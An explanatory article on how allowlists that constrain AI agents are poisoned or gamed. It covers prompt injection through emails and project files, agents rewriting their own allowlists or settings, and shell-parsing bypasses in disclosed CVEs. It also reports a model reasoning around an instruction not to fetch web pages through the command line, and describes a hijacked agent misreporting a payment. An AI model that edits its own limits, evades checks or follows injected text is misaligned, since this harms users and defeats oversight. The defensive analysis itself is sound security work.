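# How allowlists that constrain AI agents get poisoned or gamed

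## What an allowlist is and what it does against a hijacked agent

An allowlist is a list of what a computer system may run, use or contact, with a check that blocks everything else. Security staff have long used allowlists to control which programs run on office computers, and developers now use them to limit AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, fetching web pages or sending payments. Its allowlist names the permitted commands, websites, tools or payees. It is meant to limit the damage when someone takes control of the agent through text it reads.

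### Prompt injection and the hijacked agent

The language model inside an agent receives all its input as a single run of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page the agent has opened. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing an instruction into something the agent will read, and the model treats it as if it had come from the user. A hijacked agent is one that is following such an instruction. The attacker only needs a way to put text in front of the agent, not a password or access to the machine. If the agent reads a mailbox, knowing the email address is enough.

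*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. SQL injection, an older flaw, lets text typed into a web form run as a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data never runs. David C argues that developers can't enforce such a separation in a language model, because internally it only predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may never be completely cured. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf.

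Models differ a great deal in how easily they can be hijacked this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability correlated only weakly with resistance. Newer models have improved. In July 2026, Anthropic put an attacker's chance of succeeding within fifteen tries at 2.0% for its Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for the best competing model it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published that September, ranks that model ahead of all its predecessors on the same benchmark.

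Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who keeps trying may get through. In one of the July tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the tries against Opus 5 succeeded (with the model's extended reasoning switched on), but at least one try succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An extra filter on what the tools returned reduced that to 4. Anthropic describes the setup as deliberately permissive, because real attackers can seldom rehearse against their target and each failure risks detection. In a separate browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but it covers ten tries per scenario, and sending another email takes an attacker almost no effort, so whoever runs the agent still has to plan for an attack that succeeds. David C therefore advises designers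 to rely more on safeguards that contain no AI and that constrain what the system can do, and less on keeping hostile text away from the model. An allowlist is one such safeguard.

### The rule

The standard definitions of allowlist and denylist predate AI agents and use the older terms whitelist and blacklist. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a whitelist as a list of entities authorized to be present or active on a system, and a blacklist as a list of entities known to be associated with malicious activity. NIST's glossary now lists the 2015 whitelisting definition under *application allowlisting*.

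What separates an allowlist from a denylist is the treatment of anything nobody thought of. Let *r* be a request from the agent, *L* the allowlist and *D* a denylist. Then:

- Allowlist: permit *r* if and only if there is some entry *e* in *L* such that match(*r*, *e*) is true.
- Denylist: permit *r* if and only if there is no entry *d* in *D* such that match(*r*, *d*) is true.

A request "matches" an entry if it passes whatever test decides that it falls under that entry. An unforeseen request matches nothing, so an allowlist refuses it and a denylist lets it through. Sedgewick and colleagues make this the main argument for using allowlists to control which programs can run, because antivirus software has to recognise malware to block it, whereas an allowlist stops malware that no one has seen before.

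The argument is, if anything, stronger for agents. David C warns against filters that search incoming text for known attack phrases, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. However the attacker words it, stolen money has to arrive in some account and stolen data at some address the attacker can read, so a list of eleven approved payees doesn't need updating when someone finds a new phrasing.

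Many systems add a category between allowed and blocked, which Sedgewick and colleagues call a graylist. It holds items that nobody has yet classed as safe or harmful, and the system may refer them to a user or administrator. For agents, this usually takes the form of an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it.

Actual products mix these rules. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, checks a request against its deny rules first, then the rules that call for approval, then its allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome. Wallet policies at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase are broadly similar, since within one policy a matching reject rule overrides any matching accept rule. If a request matches no rule, Coinbase's system refuses it when some rule covers that type of operation and accepts it when none does. So if a customer writes an allowlist of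 destinations for one type of operation and forgets another type, the forgotten type is unrestricted.

Suppose the attacker controls every request the agent makes. The requests that go through are exactly those that match an entry, so the harm cannot exceed what somebody could do with those requests, however gullible the model is. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) makes the same point about its checkpoint for agents' tool calls, which does not undeceive a deceived model but does keep it from acting beyond the authority of the user it serves. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) offers some empirical support. It found that an outside check, tighter than a plain allowlist, stopped most of the harmful actions that two easily hijacked models proposed.

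The bound depends on the entries, because an attacker can use any bad payee on the list. It also depends on the matching, because a loose test can accept requests that the list's author never had in mind. What each permitted action can do matters too, since a single line may permit a command that only lists files or one that can start any other program. Kodathala concedes that requests may also do harm in combination when each would pass on its own. For example, reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may posting to an approved website, but an agent that does one after the other could leak the file.

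### An office agent and its lists

Take an agent that does clerical work for a small firm. It reads the firm's mail, fetches pages from approved sites, runs a few commands and pays known suppliers. It has no tool for sending mail. Its entries are of the four common kinds:

| Kind of entry | The office agent's entries | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Convert a document to PDF, read a spreadsheet, list a folder | The agent's own program, with the operating system limiting what a running command can reach |
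| Network destinations | The tax office, a courier, two suppliers' catalogues | A network proxy |
| Tools | Read mail, fetch a page, run a command, make a payment | A gateway on a separate machine |
| Payees | The accounts of eleven suppliers | The payment provider |

A check can use only the information available where it runs. In Claude Code, the check on commands runs in the agent's own program, which compares the text of a proposed command with the written rules before running it. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules; instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. A model can get around such instructions even when nobody has hijacked it. During internal use of a near-final version of Opus 5, Anthropic recorded a case in which the model had clear instructions not to fetch web addresses through the command line, reasoned its way around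 them, and fetched a page that its ordinary web tool could not reach.

Checking a command's text cannot show what the command will do when it runs. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits what running commands can do, but it is off by default. When a user turns it on, the operating system restricts each command to certain folders and blocks its direct access to the network. According to Anthropic, these limits hold whatever command the model runs, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. The sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's file and web tools.

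Commands inside the sandbox reach the internet through a proxy, a relay program that compares the requested site's name with the approved domains. Anthropic notes that the proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic by default. It can therefore detect that the office agent is contacting the courier's website, but not what the agent is sending there.

Tools often come from tool servers, programs that offer functions to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An allowlist of tools can sit on yet another machine. Kodathala puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway refuses any tool that the policy leaves out, and the policy is kept where the agent can neither read nor change it. In tests with two agent programs, however, the built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without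 contacting the gateway. The formula above holds only if every request reaches the check, and the allowlist doesn't govern other routes an agent can take to the same effect.

The company that moves the money can hold and enforce the list of approved payees. Circle, which offers wallets through which agents spend digital dollars, lets the owner restrict a wallet to named recipients and rejects transfers to anyone else. The check runs on Circle's computers, so a hijacked agent cannot bypass it with a persuasive message, but it covers only requests sent through Circle. If the wallet has already granted an outside party a standing allowance, that party can still withdraw money by another route, where these rules don't apply.

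### One injected email

The manager tells the office agent to go through the mail and pay whatever is due. One message looks like a delivery notice from the courier but also contains instructions, invisible to a human reader, to look up the staff's bank details, send them to the attacker's website, and pay an "overdue invoice" to the attacker's account. The agent is hijacked when the model treats these instructions as part of its task, and no allowlist could have prevented that.

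The agent first opens the spreadsheet of staff details, which succeeds because reading a spreadsheet is on the list of allowed commands. It then tries to contact the attacker's website. The proxy refuses the connection because the site's name doesn't match any of its four entries, so the attacker doesn't get the data. The agent then attempts the payment, which the provider refuses because the account doesn't match any of the eleven suppliers.

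The attack has still partly worked. The bank details are now in the text the model is working from, and a later request to an approved site could leak them. The agent may also tell the manager that it has paid an invoice when it has not, because the lists restrict its tools but don't check whether its reports are true. The defence can also block legitimate payments, since the provider would have refused an invoice from a genuine new supplier in the same way.

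Suppose instead that the email asks the agent to pay a listed supplier a second time for a bill the firm settled last week. The account matches, so the payment goes through. Matching compares the name in a request with the names on a list, and does not consider why the agent made the request or whether the manager would want it. A limit on amounts would reduce the loss but would not make the mistake any easier to recognise. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same problem with the strictest check they built. The attacks that got past it used permitted actions with harmful contents, such as a false report or an email carrying a fraudulent link. They conclude that no amount of further checking of a request's details would stop these attacks.

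### Poisoning the list and gaming the list

The email failed because the attacker's website and account were not on the lists. An attacker who knows this can try to change the lists or look for something harmful that they already permit.

Poisoning the list means getting a harmful entry onto it or turning an existing entry harmful. If the attacker's account becomes the office agent's twelfth payee, a correctly working check will allow every later payment to it. An attacker can also poison the list without editing it. If the courier lets its web address lapse and a stranger registers it, the entry is unchanged since the manager approved it, but it now points to the stranger's website.

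Gaming the list means getting a harmful request through without changing the list or anything its entries name. The duplicate payment was one example. Other examples are a request worded so that a careless check mistakes it for something on the list, and an upload of the staff's bank details to a public page on a site the firm has good reason to trust.

Poisoning and gaming may look identical in the payment log, where each appears as a permitted request to a listed name, but they need different repairs. To address poisoning, the firm has to control who can add entries and review old ones. This does little against gaming, because the manager would approve every entry again. The firm instead has to change how requests are matched to the list or what a permitted action can do. Rereading the list would expose the twelfth payee but not the courier's lapsed address, because the words on the list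 are still correct. The manager would have to find out who owns the address today.

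## How entries get onto the list

An entry, such as a twelfth payee on the office agent's list, can get onto an allowlist in five main ways.

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | How long the entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor defaults | The product's developers | A guess at what most customers need | Until an update or the customer changes it |
| Administrators' settings | The organisation's IT staff | Knowledge of what the staff's work requires | Until an administrator changes it |
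| "Always allow" click | The user, in the middle of a task | One request on the screen | Until the user deletes it |
| Files supplied with a project | Whoever wrote the project | At most, the user's word that the folder is safe | While the file stays and the user trusts the folder |
| The agent's own writes | The agent, or whoever has hijacked it | Whatever the agent has read | Until somebody notices |

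A request goes through if it matches any entry on the list, regardless of how that entry was added. A payee from a downloaded file is treated the same as one the manager added after phoning the supplier. The list *L* contains the entries from all five routes, so an attacker only needs to get an entry in through the weakest one.

### Vendor defaults

An agent with an empty allowlist would stop for approval at every step, so vendors ship the list partly filled. Customers who never open the settings accept these entries without seeing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's built-in list as covering tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has similar defaults for the agents it hosts, including GitHub's Copilot. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common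 read-only commands run without a prompt by default, while risky ones such as deletion need approval.

Sometimes the default allowlist is too broad. In June 2026 Splunk (2026), which sells software for analysing machine data, disclosed such a flaw in its AI Toolkit (CVE-2026-20265). The toolkit's default list of allowed domains did not confine its agents to approved outside sites. A user with few privileges could make the toolkit send requests to an attacker's server, which could expose private data. Splunk rated the flaw as medium severity (4.3 out of 10) and fixed it in version 5.7.4.

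Customers who can't upgrade can work around the problem by writing an explicit list of domains and checking that enforcement, a separate setting, is turned on. With enforcement off, the toolkit ignores the list and its agents can connect anywhere. An administrator could therefore have written a careful list that had no effect, and rereading the list would not have revealed the problem.

A default can also be sensible for one purpose and unsafe for another. VS Code's developers had built in a list of trusted domains, mostly Microsoft's and GitHub's own, for a different feature. When Copilot gained a tool for fetching web pages, the tool used the same list to decide which sites needed no approval. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how a GitHub security researcher used this tool to extract a private access token. The immediate cause was a careless comparison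 of addresses, but the developers also separated the tool from the list and made it ask before opening any address it had not seen before. The separation seems not to have lasted everywhere. According to VS Code's current documentation, the trusted domains again determine which sites the agent may contact in one older type of session, though the user must still approve what comes back.

Only the vendor can correct a default for everyone, and vendors sometimes stop maintaining their products. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of recent flaws in coding agents, notes that the developers of the agent Roo Code archived it in May 2026. People can still install and run it, but any fault in its built-in rules is now permanent.

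### Administrators' settings

An organisation can replace or tighten the defaults for all its staff at once. GitHub (2026) announced in July that administrators could deliver Copilot settings through the device-management systems built into Windows and macOS, or from a file on machines that don't use those systems. In VS Code, they can disable the more permissive approval levels, require manual approval for particular tools and make the sandbox mandatory.

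Administrators are better placed than most to judge an entry because they can find out which sites a job requires before anyone is waiting for the answer. But they may overestimate what a setting does. In VS Code, for example, a managed default for the approval level sets only the level at which a session starts. The user can then switch to any level the organisation has not blocked, including one that runs every tool call without confirmation.

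The agent's program also has to check that the administrators' file came from the administrators. On Windows, Claude Code used to read machine-wide settings from a folder that any ordinary user could create, and it did not check who owned the folder. Such a user could plant a settings file there, and Claude Code would apply it as the organisation's own. The file could include a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-35603, also affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Developers can prevent such flaws by having the program check the folder's owner before loading the file, or by keeping the file where only administrators can write.

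### The "always allow" click

When a request matches no entry, many agents stop and ask the user for approval. The prompt often includes a "don't ask again" option, and choosing it creates an entry. The user is usually trying to get something else done when making this decision.

Claude Code users approve nearly all requests for permission. Anthropic earlier put the rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. Most requests concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the work plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they can say no when they stop to read.

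Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on how well people review these prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had less reason to take care because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces the prompts. Neither point explains the decline over a session. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the general problem that people who must approve too many actions stop paying close attention to them.

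A tired user who clicks "always allow" on a dangerous command approves future uses of it as well as the current one. According to the documentation for Copilot sessions in VS Code, the default is to allow a request once, but a dropdown offers broader approvals. These last for the current session or, if the user chooses "always", are saved and still apply after a restart. For a terminal command, the user can approve the exact command or a prefix that VS Code suggests, and a prefix covers any arguments that come after it. For a web page, approval covers the whole host named in the prompt, though not its subdomains. For a file, approval can extend to a folder, which VS Code takes to be the entire surrounding code repository if there is one.

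When a user clicks to approve a request permanently, they have judged only that request, but the entry this creates permits every later request that matches it. Suppose the office agent asks to convert a courier's invoice to PDF, and the manager, who has seen forty such prompts that morning, permanently approves the converter. The entry now covers every document the agent can open and every option the converter has, although the manager considered neither the other documents nor the options.

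The gap is widest for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they are given. Because the agent can write that code itself, an entry for Python permits almost anything that an entry for "any command" would. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any command outright and "another 43%" have interpreter rules that are nearly as permissive. The wording doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who has written a rule has in effect removed the check. In the second, about a quarter of all active users have done so. In addition, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips approval.

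Anthropic responded by having Claude Code ask users for approval less often. In its auto mode, now the default on most plans, a second model judges each action that the permission rules have not already settled. Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code in this mode, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the second model. Narrower rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, mostly because it treated a remark by the user as consent to more than the user meant. People who click "always allow" make a similar mistake about how much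 they have approved.

Even a careful user can judge only what a confirmation dialog shows. In VS Code, a web page or chat message can offer a new tool server that the user installs with one click and a confirmation. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-41613, in which the dialog showed five fields of the server's configuration while VS Code installed ten. An attacker could put the harmful part in the hidden five, which included environment variables that can change how a program behaves. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and Oasis Security advises users to install version 1.119.1 or later.

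### Files supplied with a project

Programmers often download other people's projects. A project folder can include settings for the tools that work on it, so that everyone on a team has the same configuration. For coding agents, these settings can include a list of tool servers. A tool server is often a program on the user's own machine, and the settings give the command that starts it. If the agent starts the listed servers without asking, whoever wrote the project can run any command on the computer of anyone who opens it.

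Two advisories of October 2026 concern this fault. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, disclosed that its agent Junie CLI could run code through the tool-server settings of an untrusted project. It gave few details, and fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-111091) in version 26.8.3. The other advisory concerns ZCode, an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai. When version 3.11.2.6792 opened a project, it connected to every tool server named in the project's settings and directly ran the start command of any local one. The person who found this flaw (CVE-2026-88755) also showed a second stage, in which a doctored tool description led the agent to send the user's ZCode credentials file to an outside server. Cornelißen, who reports both cases, could not tell from the advisory whether newer versions of ZCode fix the flaw, and advises readers not to open unfamiliar projects in it. The review points out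 that neither product asked for approval, so the attacker had no approval step to bypass.

The same fault has appeared in several tools. OSV's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, recorded it in December 2025 in versions of the code editor Zed before 0.218.2-pre. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57860* describes it in ForgeCode, a command-line coding agent. Hyrax (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found it in Amazon's assistant Amazon Q, with "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". The servers that Amazon Q started inherited the developer's active login to Amazon's cloud, and Wiz demonstrated the flaw by using that login to run a command there. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 1.65.0 of the affected component by putting a trust check in front of the project's settings.

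Projects also supply written guidance for agents, such as notes on coding style, and this guidance can end up granting permission too. Mindgard's *From Project Guidance to Command Execution* reports an earlier flaw in Junie, CVE-2026-41153, that allowed such guidance to cause commands to run. JetBrains fixed it in December 2025.

Most vendors use a trust prompt, which asks the user whether to trust a folder before the agent acts on the folder's settings. These prompts vary widely in detail. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 study of four coding agents, found that Gemini CLI listed the project's tool servers by name, Cursor's command-line agent warned about tool servers without listing them, and GitHub's Copilot CLI asked only whether to trust the folder. Claude Code had once warned about the servers specifically, but version 2.1 replaced that warning with a general safety check that didn't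 mention them.

The wording mattered because a project's settings could also approve the project's own tool server in advance. The user then only had to press Enter once at Claude Code's general question to start the server, which ran with the user's full access to the machine. Anthropic had already patched a related flaw in October 2025 so that servers waited until the dialog had appeared, but that patch does not tell users which servers are waiting.

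According to Cornelißen's summary of its documentation, Claude Code asks the user before it uses a project's tool servers in an interactive session. When it runs unattended or inside another program, it loads them without asking. Companies often run agents unattended to test code that outsiders have submitted, where a hostile project is most likely to turn up. An owner can at least block individual servers by name.

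Trust in a folder also covers later changes to its files, which users may not expect. The files can change when a project's contributors send updates or when the user switches to another branch, a parallel version of the files. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* showed how a malicious proposed change could run code on the machine of a developer who had already trusted the project. It quotes the vendor as replying that trust extends to whatever arrives in the folder later, including other branches, and that the prompt is not meant to stop malicious changes to a trusted repository. VS Code's trust prompt works the same way.

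This position has some merit, since active projects may change many times a day and a prompt at every change would soon join the 97%. But it also lets the user's one answer cover settings written later. A narrower rule would trigger a new prompt only when the settings that start programs change, which is rare in most projects.

### The agent's own writes

A coding agent can edit the allowlist that constrains it if the list is stored in a file the agent can write to. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026) points out that an agent must be able to change its current project to function, and that projects contain configuration files full of dangerous settings.

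An entry that lets the agent write to the file holding *L* damages the defence more than a merely careless entry does. The defence described in the first section limits a hijacked agent to what its entries permit. But if the agent can edit *L*, the attacker can have it add whatever entry the attack needs and then make the request that the new entry permits. The agent still makes only permitted requests, but the attacker can make any request permitted by adding an entry for it.

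A clear early case is Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. It kept its list of approved commands in the user's VS Code settings, outside the project folder. Most agents could not write there, but Amp could. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed that instructions hidden in a source file could make Amp add commands to its own allowlist or register a new tool server, which Amp started at once. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of hearing about it.

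Copilot's version of the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, didn't even require a new allowlist entry. Copilot could write files in the project folder without approval, and VS Code read some of its settings from there. One of those settings, an experimental feature present in ordinary installations, turned off every confirmation, which made the allowlist irrelevant. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how a hijacked agent could turn this setting on and then run commands freely, allowing the attacker to take over the developer's machine.

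VS Code showed the user the agent's edits, with buttons to keep or undo them, but only after saving them to disk. It also reloaded its settings as soon as they changed, so an edit to the settings could take effect before the user approved it. The researcher at GitHub who tested this had the agent change the settings for a tool server, and the substituted program ran before there was time to review the edit.

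Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, two other researchers found it independently, and Microsoft fixed it in that August's security update. A more general fix followed in VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), which made the agent ask for confirmation before editing sensitive files such as settings and let the user specify which files count, as GitHub (2025) explained when announcing the release. VS Code also stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder. In their security guidance, VS Code's developers warn that the confirmation does not guarantee against changes made by commands and other tools, so an agent may still be able to change a sensitive file by running a command. They also warn that modes which approve actions automatically can bypass the confirmation.

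Amazon's coding agent Kiro had the same weakness a year later. Vaughan (2026) describes how hidden text on a web page could make Kiro register an attacker's tool server, which then sent out details identifying the machine. Amazon patched this flaw, CVE-2026-10591, by marking certain files as protected, so that the agent needs explicit approval to write to them. Vaughan thinks this treats the symptom and that the real fault is an architecture that lets an agent write to the files that set its limits. The criticism has some force, because the patch returns the decision to a user who approves nearly everything. But requests to edit a settings file are much rarer than requests to run a command, and people may look more closely at an unusual prompt. The published approval figures don't separate the two kinds of request.

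The alternative is to put the file out of the agent's reach, which takes more care than it might seem. Claude Code's sandbox made one settings file read-only, but before version 2.1.2 it failed to protect the project's main settings file if that file did not exist when the program started. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and put a hook in it, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox at the next start, with the user's access to the machine.

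In October 2026 the Argentine developer Valentín Torassa described finding much the same hole in his own firewall for agents, in *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env* (Torassa, 2026). The firewall runs as a hook inside Claude Code or Codex, where it checks every tool call against a written policy and refuses whatever the policy does not permit. It protected its policy and its log but not the settings that decide whether it runs. A hijacked agent could create a settings file that disabled all hooks, and the next session would start without the firewall. It could also register a tool server that bypassed the firewall. An agent with permission to switch branches could move to one with a different policy file, which would change the rules without the agent having to name the file.

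Version 0.4.0 of the firewall protects the surrounding program's settings files even before they exist, because the attack consists of creating one. It also lets the owner pin the policy by recording its hash, a short string that changes if the file does. If the policy no longer matches the recorded hash, the firewall refuses every call until a person has reviewed the new policy and recorded its hash. The hash has to be stored outside the project because, as Torassa observes, anyone who rewrites the policy could otherwise rewrite the hash too.

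Protecting an agent's settings from that agent may still not be enough. Rehberger points out that developers often use several agents on one project, and each keeps its configuration in the project folder. A hijacked agent that cannot change its own allowlist might add a command to another agent's. The safeguards therefore have to cover every file that controls any agent on the machine.

### Why entries pile up

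Users can add an entry with one click when they need it. To remove one, they have to open the settings when no task requires it and work out what a line written months ago was for. They also have less reason to remove entries, because a missing entry interrupts work and someone soon complains, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble until an attacker exploits it. Lists therefore grow unless someone prunes them. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with standing shell rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

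VS Code has one command that shows the saved tool approvals for review and another that clears them all. Clearing them is quick and safe, but the prompts then start again, along with the fatigue that led to the entries in the first place. Sessions on a remote machine keep their own approvals, so someone who cleans up the list on a laptop may leave a second list untouched on a server. Auto mode in Claude Code suspends the broad rules without deleting them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

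An expiry date removes entries without relying on anyone to remember them. The check permits a request only if it matches an entry whose date has not passed, so a forgotten entry eventually leads to a refusal or a new prompt instead of a standing permission. Session approvals in VS Code are a crude version of this, since they expire when the session ends. Lists that a model writes for a single task expire even sooner.

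Expiry limits how long a bad entry remains usable. This helps when the entry is for a supplier the firm used once or a site someone needed for a week. It does little against a hijacked agent that adds an entry and uses it seconds later. Expiry also creates more prompts, because users are asked again about every expired entry they still need, and users who approve 97% of prompts will probably renew entries without reading them. Short expiry periods therefore suit entries for occasional work, and longer ones suit commands an agent runs every day.

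A periodic review, unlike an expiry date, can check whether an entry was ever a good idea. Someone with time to read through the list can spot a rule for an interpreter, or a tool server that nobody recognises. But most lists don't include enough information to judge each entry. VS Code stores a terminal approval as a command or pattern with "true" beside it, which shows what the rule permits but not who approved it, when or for what job. Without those details, a cautious reviewer will leave the entry alone in case something depends on it. A firm that records an owner and a reason for each payee can ask the owner whether the entry should stay.

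A pin like Torassa's forces a review whenever the file changes, no matter how recently someone last looked at it. It would catch the twelfth payee on the day it appeared but would never prompt anyone to recheck the other eleven, so a firm that uses pins still needs dates or reviews for the original entries.

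## How a request is compared with the list

Even a list with no bad entries protects the office agent's firm only if the check correctly identifies which requests the entries cover. This is easy for payees, because the check only has to compare two account numbers. It is harder for commands, because a command is a line of text in a small programming language, and the check has to determine from the text what the line will do.

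### From a line of text to a running program

Suppose the office agent wants to list the contents of the invoices folder.

1. The model writes the command as a line of text.
2. A checker inside the agent's program reads the line and compares it with the entries.
3. If the line passes, the agent's program hands it to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The shell rewrites the line before acting on it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their stored values, and runs any command nested inside the line so that it can insert the output.
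4. The shell starts whatever program the rewritten line names, and that program then reads its own options and settings.

The checker checks the command line before the shell rewrites it. Most published flaws arise because the checker and the shell parse the same text differently.

The form of an entry determines which commands it matches. *Permission Rules*, WorkBuddy's documentation for the coding agent CodeBuddy, describes three forms. An exact entry matches one command, character for character. A prefix entry matches any command that starts with certain words, and a wildcard entry allows any text in a marked position. When one line chains several commands together, CodeBuddy checks each one separately. Otherwise, a prefix entry for listing folders would also match any command chained after the listing.

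The first section argued that a hijacked agent can do no more harm than its entries permit. For commands, that argument needs an extra condition. Let *t* be the text of a command and *w* the state of the machine when the command runs, meaning its files and settings. Let C(*t*) be the set of actions that the checker infers from the text, and X(*t*, *w*) the set of actions that the machine carries out. The checker permits *t* if every action in C(*t*) matches an entry. The limit on harm is then guaranteed only if

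X(*t*, *w*) ⊆ C(*t*),

which means that the machine does nothing the checker failed to infer. The condition can fail because the checker misread *t*. It can also fail because of something in *w*, which the checker didn't look at.

### Misreading the text

The crudest mistake is to check only part of the command line. mcp-shell, a tool server that runs commands for agents, compared only the first word with its allowlist, which included a shell by default. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55581*, a request that began with the shell's name could therefore run any other command. Version 0.6.0 fixed this.

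Claude Code runs commands without asking if it classifies them as read-only. CVE-2025-66032 was a flaw in this check. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a December 2025 notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 1.0.93 misread short-form options and the variable that the shell uses to separate words. An attacker who could get text in front of the agent could exploit these errors to run any code. INCIBE lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.7 on a newer one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out.

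RyotaK (2026) reported the flaw after noticing Claude Code run a command without approval and looking for the reason. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* groups the resulting bypasses by cause. Three of the eight relied on dangerous options that the check failed to filter, two on options that Claude Code and the program interpreted differently, and one on a chain of variables that the shell expanded into a command.

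Cornelißen describes two advisories from October 2026 that show the same kind of error in other products. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, analysed each command with a parser, a program that breaks text into its grammatical parts. An attacker could hide a command inside a quoted value that the shell would unpack only when the line ran. The parser found only a harmless permitted command at the end of the line, but the shell ran both. Mistral fixed this flaw (CVE-2026-109429, severity 8.8) in version 2.25.4 on 12 September, a month before the advisory appeared.

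Roo Code's flaw (CVE-2026-110202, also 8.8) arose because it removed redirections, the parts of a command that send its output somewhere other than the screen, before comparing the command with the list. Its pattern for finding them removed too much, and what remained looked like a harmless permitted command. The shell ran the original line, treated that harmless word as the name of an output file, and executed what came after it. An attacker can exploit this only if the user has turned on automatic approval for commands. The developers have abandoned Roo Code, so the flaw remains in every version up to the last, 3.54.0. GitHub's *Potential Remote Code Execution via Bash Parameter Expansion and Indirect Reference* (2025) records that they fixed an earlier flaw in September 2025, in which Roo Code misread variables that refer to other variables.

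### Options that change what a command does

A checker can parse a command correctly and still classify it wrongly, because many ordinary programs have options that let them do things beyond their main purpose. A file-search program, for example, may have an option to run a second program on everything it finds.

*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacking three popular agents this way, each with a single prompt. Trail of Bits did not name the agents because the vendors were still dealing with its reports. The first agent let the model run a project's tests with any options, including one that specifies another program to run them through. The second blocked the best-known dangerous options and asked the user before creating files, but Trail of Bits found two permitted commands with unrestricted options and used one to write a file and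 the other to execute it. The third gave the model a search tool instead of direct access to commands, but the tool inserted the search text unchanged into a command, so text that looked like an option worked as one.

mcp-shell had this problem too. Its default list permitted git, the standard program for tracking versions of a project, without restricting git's options, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55582* describes how one of them could start any other command.

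An unrestricted file path can be as harmful as an unrestricted option. The security company HiddenLayer (2025) lists a September 2026 flaw in Mistral Vibe (CVE-2026-87988) that came from adding 31 commands to the set it approves automatically as read-only. Mistral Vibe usually restricts commands to the project folder, but it did not restrict these, so the agent could use them to read files anywhere on the machine.

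### Commands built into the shell

Some commands are built into the shell rather than stored as separate programs on the disk. They include the commands that set environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. In January 2026 the security company Pillar Security disclosed that the code editor Cursor overlooked several of these built-in commands (CVE-2026-22708). According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, Cursor's checker looked for programs on the disk, so a built-in command ran without a prompt even when the allowlist was empty.

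Changing a setting does no immediate damage, but some settings name a program that another command will start, such as the one git uses to display its output. A hijacked agent could change that setting without a prompt, then propose an ordinary git command. The user would see an accurate prompt for a harmless command and approve it, and git would start the attacker's program. In the notation above, the first command changed *w*, and the second exploited that change with a harmless *t*. A user with a well-chosen allowlist was worse off than one without, because the second command would also run without a prompt.

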